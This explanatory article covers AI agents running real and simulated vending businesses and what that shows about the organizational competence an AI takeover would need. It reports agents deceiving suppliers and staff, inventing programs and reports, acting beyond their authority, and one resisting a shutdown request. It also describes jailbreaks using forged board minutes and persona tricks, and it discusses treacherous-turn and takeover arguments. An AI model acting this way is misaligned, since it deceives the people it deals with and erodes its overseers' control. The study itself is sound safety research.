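# AI agents running businesses and managing resources as evidence on organizational competence

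## What is organizational competence, and why look for it in AI-run shops?

Since 2024, researchers have put AI agents in charge of vending machines, shops, cafés, budgets and simulated companies. Some of these businesses serve real customers and handle real money, like Project Vend, a small shop in an office of the AI company Anthropic. Others exist only in software, like Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. The experiments are of commercial interest because firms will want to know whether a business can survive under an AI agent's management. They also bear on AI safety, because an AI system that tried to take power from people would have to raise money, direct others and follow its plans consistently for a long time. Running a shop is a cheap and fairly harmless way to test how well current systems do these things.

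Organizational competence is the ability to keep an enterprise going and growing over months. It differs from skill at the separate jobs inside the enterprise. Someone can write an excellent letter to a supplier and price cola sensibly, but still ruin a shop by forgetting what they ordered.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model with access to tools, running in a loop, so that it acts over many steps without a person directing each one. At each turn of the loop, software shows the model its instructions and the recent history of the job. The model writes a request, for example to email a wholesaler or look up the bank balance. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the history for the next turn. Researchers call this software the scaffold. It also supplies the tools, notes and reminders, and it can affect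 the results a good deal. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a basic loop with a few additions, because a more elaborate scaffold can improve a model's performance but may favour some models over others.

Long jobs are hard for such a system because the model carries no memory from one step to the next. At each step it has only what it learned in training and the text the scaffold gives it. That text must fit within the context window, a limit measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Backlund and Petersson gave their agents the most recent 30,000 tokens of history, somewhat over 20,000 English words. To keep older information, the agents could write notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database they could search by meaning.

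The context window can usually hold a one-hour task's instructions, everything the model has tried and all the results, but it cannot hold all of that for a job of several months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI benchmarks, describes the simulated year in the second version of Vending-Bench as spanning many millions of tokens. Suppose an agent pays on Monday for a crate of crisps due eight days later. If the order is no longer in the window by then, the agent can keep track of it only if it wrote an accurate note and looks for that note. Larger windows help, but even with a complete record, the agent may still miss the line that matters that day.

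The delay between decisions and their effects adds a further difficulty. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, contrasts a seller's work with tests that end once a task or transaction is finished. A seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards, so a bad price or a careless order may look fine for weeks.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has speculated that long-term coherence was what language models lacked. Long-term coherence means staying consistent with one's own goals, records and earlier decisions over thousands of steps. Backlund and Petersson built their test around Schulman's guess. They chose a vending machine because every sub-task is very simple, so if an agent fails, the length of the job is a more likely cause than its difficulty.

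### The parts of the job

Running a shop takes more than coherence. An agent may succeed at some of the work and fail at the rest, so it helps to separate eight abilities.

*Holding a goal* means that an agent told to make a profit is still trying to make one in the fourth month, after many friendly customers have asked for favours. *Keeping records* means knowing that sixty cans are ordered and paid for but not yet in the machine. *Allocating money* means deciding how much to spend and on what. Backlund and Petersson's agents start with $500 and pay $2 a day to operate the machine, so an agent that spends all its cash on slow-selling stock may be unable to pay the fee.

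*Acting unprompted* is easy to overlook because most uses of language models begin with a person's request. An example is a shopkeeper ordering extra cold drinks before a hot weekend without being asked. *Directing people or other agents* means, for example, telling an assistant to restock the shelves and then checking whether the assistant did it. Agents can't do physical work themselves, so they have to do this constantly. It can also be most of the job. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that in the shops and cafés of the start-up Andon Labs, a lead agent oversees sub-agents that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics.

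*Resisting exploitation* includes refusing a customer who claims a discount that does not exist. Suppliers can be worse than customers, and Epoch AI lists adversarial suppliers and refund demands among the difficulties new to the second version of Vending-Bench. *Recovering from mistakes* means that a shopkeeper who has ordered the same crate twice cancels one order or sells the surplus, then corrects the books to prevent further errors. *Growing* means investing a good month's profit in a second machine or a new product that earns more than it costs.

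The eight are not independent. A shopkeeper who cannot find last month's invoice cannot tell that this month's price is a swindle, so what looks like gullibility may be bad record-keeping. Separating them is still useful, because a failure at any one of them could explain why a shop lost money.

### Deceiving early, organizing late

The safety argument starts from misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that such a system may have good reason to hide this, because people who detect misalignment will often shut the system down or modify it, and either could prevent it from achieving its goals. The AI might then cooperate while it is weak and strike once it is strong enough, which Bostrom named the "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from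 a 2014 book.

In Bostrom's version, the system gives no warning. The ordering argument gives some reason to hope for a warning, because the skills a treacherous system would use may not develop at the same time. The argument combines points from several writers.

Language models plausibly learn to deceive early because their training data contains so much deception. They learn from a trillion or more tokens of websites and books, and Roger Dearnaley's forum post *Interpreting the learning of deceit* points out that this text includes many millions of examples of lying. A model learns to imitate these along with everything else. Developers then train the model further by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Dearnaley argues that if a little flattery or false candour earns a better score, this training can draw on deceptive behaviour the model has already learned, instead of having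 to create it.

Taking power requires much more than lying. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists what might matter: money, computing resources, secrecy, human labour (which the system would have to obtain by paying, promising, persuading or threatening) and influence over institutions. Carlsmith stresses that getting and keeping power is not a trivial step from seeking it, and that outperforming the best individual workers does not imply outperforming the best human organizations. In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt makes the related point that even if an AI escaped easily from a reckless company, it would still have to out-compete humanity. Organizational competence is one part of takeover competence, the mix of abilities that would let a system gain and keep large-scale power against opposition.

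The remaining premise, that organizational competence arrives late, is the least secure part of the argument. Models may well have the knowledge to run a shop, since their training data includes management textbooks and business correspondence. The case for lateness has to be that running a shop for months is different from knowing how to do it. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous error once in every thousand steps. It would pass a test of twenty steps 98% of the time, but its chance of getting through 2,000 steps, the length of a run in Backlund and Petersson's experiment, would be about 14%. Real errors are seldom ruinous if someone notices them, which is why recovery belongs on the list of abilities. If the error rate fell to one in ten thousand, the chance of getting through the 2,000 steps would rise to about 82%, so competence over long stretches could arrive late but develop quickly once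 it does.

Dearnaley's post argues that sporadic deceit is concerning, but becomes a potential threat to humanity only in a system that is very capable, has long-term memory and has a personality fixed enough to stick to a plan. An agent can lie to a customer once without keeping any records, but to maintain a false set of accounts for six months it must keep track of the true figures, the false figures and who has seen which. Sustained deception therefore takes organizational competence, so it may appear only later, even if simple lies appear early.

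If all this is right, there should be a period when misaligned systems can deceive people and are perhaps inclined to seek power, but are too disorganized to succeed. Carlsmith calls such failures "warning shots" and thinks they are plausible, because weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will correct them. Greenblatt similarly expects that serious misalignment will probably become plausible substantially before AI systems have enough capability and freedom of action for the overall risk to be high. Greenblatt also expects the risk to rise steeply after that. If AI systems triple the pace of AI research and the developer takes no special precautions, Greenblatt estimates a danger equivalent to a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to about 5% at ten times the pace and about 25% when the research is fully automated. Greenblatt says these are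 guesses, but they suggest that the period of failed attempts might be short.

An older argument reaches the same hopeful conclusion and is easily confused with this one. In 2016, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to the treacherous turn on the grounds that learning to fake human values is harder than learning to have them, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated" (quoted in the LessWrong forum's entry *Treacherous Turn*). On that view, a bad system gives itself away by lying badly. Language models have weakened this argument because, as Dearnaley explains, they learn how to deceive from their training data. The ordering argument still holds because it only requires the system to be a clumsy manager, even if it lies fluently.

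Systems that recognize their own limits may give little warning through open misbehaviour. A footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* raises the possibility that seeing the benefits of power takes much the same awareness as seeing the downside of getting caught. The period of open misbehaviour could then be very short or absent, because a system that can see it is a poor organizer would wait.

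Waiting is also risky, however. Developers may retrain the system with different goals or abandon it for a newer model, so a system that waits until it is certain of victory may lose the chance to try, as the forum post *Can the AI afford to wait* describes. Whether this risk outweighs the benefits of waiting probably depends on how fast models replace one another and how well a given system can judge its odds, which theory alone can't tell us. A visible failure would not necessarily lead to a cure, either. Carlsmith warns that a developer who penalizes a model for lying may end up teaching it to avoid only the lies that people detect.

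### What a shop could show

Researchers studying loss of control have mostly examined properties other than organizational competence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, covering eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, but the review rated it only "weakly plausible" because the test conditions were artificial. For autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running, the review found two studies, which disagreed. This difference in evidence doesn't support the ordering argument, because researchers have tested deception more often. The eight properties don't include the ability to run an organization. The closest is agency, which covers autonomy, generality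 and the complexity of goals.

AI-run shops can fill some of that gap. Backlund and Petersson observe that running a vending machine involves acquiring capital, which many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require. But the claim to test is that organizational competence arrives later than other skills, and one experiment on one model cannot settle that. Evidence for the claim would be a model that writes persuasive emails, bargains well and can explain stock control to a novice, but loses track of its own shop by the third month. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern held over several generations of models while their performance on short tasks kept improving. The best evidence would be a single run in which an agent lies competently to a supplier but cannot remember what it bought.

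A model that kept a shop profitable for months without anyone rescuing it would count against the claim that organizational competence develops late, at least for organization on that small scale. Evidence that management and deception improve together from one model to the next would also count against it, as would a simple fix. If a notebook and a daily reminder are enough to make a failing model run a shop well, it already had most of the ability and lacked equipment.

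Profit alone is a poor guide to organizational competence. *AutoVend* makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An agent can make money because its market is undemanding or because it cheats its suppliers, and it can lose money because its location is bad. Generous discounts are especially hard to interpret. The agent may be unable to stick to its goal, or its developers may simply have trained it to please whoever is talking to it. Telling these explanations apart requires reading the logs order by order and message by message.

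Running a shop well also does not reveal an agent's goals. Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, saw no reason to expect treacherous turns to be especially likely, and proposed studying them in experiments on AI systems below human level. An AI-run shop can serve as such an experiment up to a point, but Bostrom's story includes a long period in which each smarter system causes fewer accidents and earns more trust. During that period, the shop's records would look the same whether the agent was honest or was hiding its goals until it could act on them.

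## How did the first AI shopkeeper do with real customers and real money?

The first shop in Project Vend lost money. As Sherry reports in *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in the company's San Francisco office from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770 over that period. Later in the year, newer models with better tools made a profit in most weeks, although customers who tried to trick them still often succeeded.

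### Phase one: five weeks with Claude Sonnet 3.7

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, baskets stacked on top and an iPad where customers paid. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, the start-up that had built Vending-Bench, to see how the simulated job would go in the physical world. According to the instructions excerpted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent owned a vending machine, had to earn a profit from it and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius.

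Claudius could search the web, set prices on the iPad, keep notes and talk to customers through Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also email wholesalers to order stock and ask Andon Labs' staff to restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee. All of these emails went to Andon Labs' staff, and nobody told Claudius that the staff also played the wholesalers. So although the customers and money were real, Claudius never dealt with a supplier who wanted to cheat it.

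Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. After another employee suggested taking orders in advance, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service for special requests. It also turned down orders for dangerous goods. Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*, lists methamphetamine, broadswords and flails among the things employees tried to order.

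Claudius's pricing was much worse. One employee asked, half joking, for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, and others then wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching its costs, so it lost money on what could have been a profitable product line. Lewis-Kraus reports that selling cubes too cheaply cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day in April. If the shop was worth about $900 that morning, it lost about $150 on the cubes, well over half of its loss for the whole run.

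Claudius did little better with ordinary goods. It ordered more stock when supplies ran low, but it raised a price in response to demand only once, when it increased the price of a Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Another time, a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost about $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had invented.

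Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius said this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The ordering argument predicts this sort of failure, in which an agent can state a problem and propose a sensible remedy but doesn't keep to it.

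The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, which had no such employee. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. According to Lewis-Kraus, it also wrote that it had telephoned Andon Labs' main office to complain, and co-founder Axel Backlund had to explain that there was no main office. Claudius then claimed that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract.

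The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, at which security staff had explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke.

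Anthropic could not say what triggered this, but acknowledged that the setup was somewhat deceptive, because Claudius had been told it was using email when it was talking to people over Slack. The invented meeting matters more for organizational competence than the blazer does, because a false note looks as reliable as a true one when the agent rereads it weeks later.

Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. But it thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better prompts, business tools and models could fix many of the failures. It suggested, for example, software to track dealings with customers and regular structured reflection on how the business was doing.

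### Seven machines by August 2025

The same kinds of mistake turned up in other offices and with other models. By August, Andon Labs had installed seven machines at AI companies and related firms. Agents running on six language models made all the business decisions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, to more than 500 users. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

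The worst commercial decision was a "Happy Hour" run by an agent on Claude Sonnet 4, in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. The agent accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. When a second customer asked for a thousand of these credits, the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit.

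When someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message estimating that the goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It eventually cancelled orders. The agent could work out that the promotion was ruinous, but did so only after a person raised the question. Even then, its accounts were wrong, because it counted the second customer's $1,000 as a major injection of cash.

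Other agents pursued plans that made little sense for a snack machine business. When a customer pretending to have a $1 million budget asked one agent for new language-processing algorithms, it wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A human reviewer stopped the email. Another agent created a board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit target and telling it to consider whether a plan was feasible helped correct this behavior.

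Some agents also invented things to satisfy the person they were talking to. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 described a nonexistent program that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. When an Andon Labs employee challenged it, the agent gave the program a name and a list of inputs, and it never admitted the invention, even under threat of being shut down. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team and made up the members' names after writing in its reasoning that it had none to give. It also produced a fake safety inspection report with a link. Andon Labs cautions that deception is hard to distinguish from forgetting and says most false statements about orders were unintentional, but these cases looked closer to deliberate.

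Agents that talked to each other also used more and more grandiose language, especially in a shop where a chief-executive agent supervised two others. Once, when Andon Labs' staff were slow to process refunds, the chief executive filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse and wrote many useless notes and tasks. Over several months, however, Andon Labs saw no subordinate agent try to overrule or bypass the chief executive, and no agent refused maintenance or shutdown.

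The shops' financial results make the agents look better than they were, because people blocked some of the worst decisions before they lost money. Pranksters copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it had little chance of telling the impostor from the employee. Nobody got a laptop, because a human had to confirm each purchase.

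### Phase two: better tools and an AI boss

Anthropic had predicted that better equipment and models would improve the shop, and its December report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes what happened when it tried them. It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which it had trained specially for shopkeeping. Some of the report's findings probably overlap with Andon Labs' findings, since agents in both reports traded under the name "Vendings and Stuff".

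Claudius now had a database for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Its inventory system always displayed what it had paid for each item. It could compare suppliers in a web browser, set itself reminders, and create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic also opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

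Two more agents joined the business. One, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. The other, Seymour Cash, was a chief executive that set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided on its financial requests. The idea came partly from the early losses. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS News in *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that one employee had got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount. Good customer records are an obvious defence because they let the agent check what it promised.

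As phase two went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Claudius became reliable at finding goods, setting prices above cost and completing sales with honest customers. Anthropic credits the compulsory checks with some of the largest gains. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic. The company compares the checks to bureaucracy, which gives an institution a memory of past mistakes. Claudius had lacked that kind of memory when it went back to offering discounts.

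Clothius helped too. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of labour let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, and this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to put logos on them.

It is doubtful that the chief executive, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, helped the shop. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full revenue from a sale. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and granted about eight times as many. Its messages called for discipline and set a quarterly sales target of $15,000, but one of them miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. On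 some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which it was supposed to correct.

Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering both the set-up and the models. Anthropic also notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts whatever the chief executive did. If displaying the purchase price was enough to stop sales at a loss, the earlier losses came mostly from missing tools, but Sonnet 4.5 might have avoided them even without the display. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

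Even the improved shop made serious errors of judgement. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with each side paying the other if the market price moved. It cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Many human shopkeepers would not know this obscure law, but they would probably question why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions.

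The agents did no better with theft. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

Claudius was also easily confused about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee falsely told Claudius that a whole department had backed one suggestion, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After more confusion, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to take back control. Anthropic wrote that the agents still needed a lot of human support to deliver goods, fill shelves and get them out of situations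 like these.

### The newsroom trial

Anthropic's employees were running out of new tricks, so in mid-November 2025 the company lent the shop to reporters at The Wall Street Journal. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) recounts the next three weeks. The business started with $1,000. A human had to approve every purchase in the first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, but in the second Claudius could place orders of up to $80 by itself. The machine had no sensors or locks, so the reporter Joanna Stern stocked it by hand and recorded what was inside.

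The first version of Claudius was strict when only a handful of people were in the chat. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and turned down requests for cigarettes and underwear. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. The agent announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" when everything would be free. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and Claudius set every price to zero.

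Claudius also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them all away. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt. The article's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, presumably because the newspaper returned the PlayStation. Stern approved purchases at this stage, so the people in charge of the safeguard were enjoying the chaos. A cautious supervisor would have kept the losses smaller.

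After a week, the newsroom switched to Sonnet 4.5 and put Seymour Cash in charge as chief executive. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with a forged document that made the business a public-benefit corporation, with a mission that included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also provided forged board minutes that suspended Seymour Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit.

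Both agents responded correctly at first. Claudius told Seymour Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and looked like attempted fraud. Seymour Cash wanted a named colleague to confirm that the meeting had happened, and ordered Claudius to accept no instructions until then. But after more discussion, Seymour Cash, the chief executive, accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

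This is stronger evidence about coherence than the Soviet vending machine, because the agents had already identified the fraud and chosen a sound way to check it, but didn't keep to their decision. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up with conversation, which made it easier for Claudius to lose track of goals and rules. Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the version Anthropic offers the public, and that earlier models would have done far worse. Few shop customers would send 140 messages for a free snack, so the trial was harsher than ordinary trade. But a fraudster attacking a larger business would have more to gain and might be just as patient.

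### Scoring the shopkeeper

The table below rates Claudius and its colleagues on the eight abilities of organizational competence. The ratings are judgements about a few shops, and the later column covers several models and set-ups.

| Ability | Phase one | Phase two and the newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a goal | Poor: went back to discounts within days | Fair with honest customers, poor under sustained pressure |
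| Keeping records | Poor: invented a payment account and a meeting | Better, with a customer database and visible costs |
| Allocating money | Poor: sold cubes below cost | Fair: most weeks profitable, but many refunds |
| Acting unprompted | Poor: most new ideas came from customers | Little evidence: people chose the tools and sites |
| Directing others | Fair: arranged restocking, then quarrelled with the restockers | Mixed: useful division of labour, lenient chief executive |
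| Resisting exploitation | Poor on price, good on dangerous goods | Poor: accepted forged minutes and a false vote |
| Recovering from mistakes | Poor: saw errors and repeated them | Mostly after a person intervened |
| Growing | None: net worth fell by about 23% | Sales spread to new cities on Anthropic's initiative |

The agent improved most clearly in the routine parts of the business, where software could show it the right figure or force it to check one, and least when a customer was actively trying to change its mind.

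Later reports suggest further progress. In June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that humans probably couldn't do much better. Petersson gave no financial accounts to support this and has a business interest in saying so. A trial with about 25 journalists at the magazine *Fortune* offers some independent evidence. They asked a newer agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference and immediately tried to make it fail. One editor forged a letter on the hotel's letterhead, naming senior staff, to make a request look official, but Vendo rejected it.

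Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. An AI shopkeeper shouldn't shut down because a customer tells it to, but refusing the same request from its operator would be a serious safety problem.

Record-keeping was still a weakness. With dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

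## Can a model run a simulated business for a whole year?

A model can now run a business for a simulated year if the business is a single vending machine. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation, gives an agent $500 and a year to make money, and the best models finish with more than thirty times that amount. In the first version of the test, in early 2025, every model stopped selling, on average, before its run was over. In one run, the highest-scoring model tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

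A simulation also allows fairer comparisons than Project Vend, in which Anthropic changed the models and the tools together. In Vending-Bench, every model gets the same machine, tools and starting money, and researchers can run each model several times to see how much the results depend on luck.

### The first version, February 2025

The agent in the first Vending-Bench bought its stock by email, as Claudius did, but no people took part. If it wrote to a real wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply, using a web search to find out what that wholesaler sells. An order had to name the products and quantities and give a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reached a storeroom a few days later. The agent then instructed a second agent, which stood in for a human worker and could fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. Each action took between five minutes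 and five hours of simulated time. The agent could also skip to the next morning, when it learned what had sold.

A formula took the place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o chose a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which sets how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The simulation then worked out each day's sales roughly like this:

units sold = base sales × price factor × weekday factor × month factor × weather factor × variety factor

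The price factor shrinks as the price rises above the reference price. Because of the weekday, month and weather factors, a sunny weekend in June brings more sales than a rainy Monday in February. The variety factor raises sales when the machine offers a good range of products and cuts them by up to half when the range is excessive. The simulation then adds random noise and caps sales at the number of items in the machine. The agent sees none of these factors and has to infer them from its sales.

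Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages a run. The score was the agent's final net worth: its cash, any money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini came second with $907. Four of the other seven models averaged less than the $500 they started with.

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and its worst result was $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, averaged $572 because of one good run. Its other four runs failed within a few days without selling anything.

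One person also played the game for five hours through a chat interface, with no more information than the models had, and ended with $844. That beat all but two of the models' averages, but the comparison is rough because the person got through only 67 simulated days and was still selling at the end, while o3-mini's simulation ran as long as 222 days. The person gained $344, or about $5 a day, so o3-mini's slightly higher score may reflect only the extra time. One session also isn't enough to tell how much human results vary. The player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt even over many games, whereas every model went bankrupt in some of its runs.

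Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run shows how good an agent of that time could be. In one email, it ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each, noting that it had 46 left and was selling six or seven a day, and eight to ten at weekends. The human player never noticed that sales depended on the day of the week. But even then, the agent kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from its storeroom. The surplus stock counted towards its score at full cost, although a real owner might have struggled to sell it.

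### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent received an email with the expected delivery date for an order and assumed that the goods would be there by the morning of that date, although they might not arrive until later. It then told the second agent to fill the machine. The second agent reported an error because the goods weren't in the storeroom, and the first agent only had to check again later to resolve it.

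In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and then another. It treated ten days without a sale as the end of the game, when the game actually ended after ten days without paying the fee. It searched for the vending machine's support team, which did not exist, and wrote to an imaginary executive team about a critical system failure. When no help came, it announced that it was closing the business.

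The simulation had no way to close the business, so it went on charging $2 a day. The agent took this for theft. It first complained about unauthorized fees, then addressed an email to the FBI's cybercrime division about an "automated cyber financial crime". Whenever the agent failed to use a tool, it received an automatic message to continue its mission. It replied that the business was dead and that the case was now "solely a law enforcement matter". By its own count, thieves had taken $24 and the other $476 was under attack, which means it had given up on the business with 95% of its starting money left. The reminders continued for hundreds of messages, and the agent never sold anything again.

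In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also mistook goods in transit for goods delivered and went looking for someone to fix the problem. Later, it stopped using its tools properly. It wrote that it was moving on to the next day but did not issue the request to do so, and it repeated this for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, paid a supplier $272.50 and checked its storeroom only once, before the delivery arrived. It concluded that the supplier had kept the money and wrote to him every day. At first it gave him 30 days' notice of legal action, but it kept shortening the deadline until one email gave him one second. By then the goods had long since arrived, and Haiku was demanding $30,926.50, most of it for the "total business destruction" it blamed on him. Haiku could write a detailed legal demand but did not check its storeroom again,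 which is the pattern to expect if the ordering argument is right.

Agents rarely recovered from such episodes, but one running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It declared its business a failure around message 245 and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages, at one point offering to search for cat videos. It then began to narrate its situation as a story and, while doing so, reread an old email, noticed the date and worked out that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It filled the machine and made some sales.

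A full context window does not explain these failures, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled up. But all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days, and an agent that sends no emails soon runs out of stock.

### The second version, November 2025

Andon Labs designed the second version using its experience with real machines. The agent now works for a full simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. It still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs tells the agent that its name is Charles Paxton and that its machine is outdoors on a street in San Francisco. It also tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count, so hoarding stock no longer helps.

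The simulated environment is harsher than in the earlier version. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then substitute a worse one. Honest suppliers also try to charge as much as they can, so an agent that accepts the first quote will usually overpay. Deliveries can come late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. However, the agent has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Because the rules and scoring changed, dollar figures from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

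An order of canned soda shows how the parts of the job fit together. The wholesale price is from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 a can. The demand formula is from the first version of Vending-Bench, and the other numbers are invented.

Suppose the agent orders 120 cans at $1.35 each, which costs $162 and leaves $338. Delivery takes five days, during which the agent pays $10 in fees and earns nothing. It then stocks the machine and prices the cans at $2.50. If that is the reference price and base sales are eight cans a day, the cans last 15 days and bring in $300. After another $30 in fees, the agent has $598, a gain of $98 in 20 days.

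If the elasticity is 2, so that a 10% price increase cuts sales by 20%, the best price is about $2.55, which would earn less than two cents a day more than $2.50. At $2.50 the agent makes $1.15 on each can, or $9.20 a day before the fee. At $3.00 it would sell an average of 4.8 cans a day and make $7.92. At $2.25 it would sell 9.6 cans and make $8.64.

Better bargaining would help much more. In the run with the $1.35 sodas, another supplier agreed to $1.00 a can, but only because Opus 5.5 falsely claimed it was already paying that. At that price, the gain on the same 120 cans would be $140 instead of $98.

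The agent must also reorder in time. With a five-day delivery and sales of eight cans a day, it has to reorder when 40 cans are left. If that delivery comes a week late, the soda slots stand empty for seven days and the agent loses about $64 in profit. A larger reserve would prevent this, but it would tie up money in soda when another product might sell faster. Refunding $2.50 to one customer also cancels the profit on about two cans. A full machine holds many products, each with its own price, supplier and delivery date, and the agent has to track all of this for 365 days.

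### How much a good player could earn

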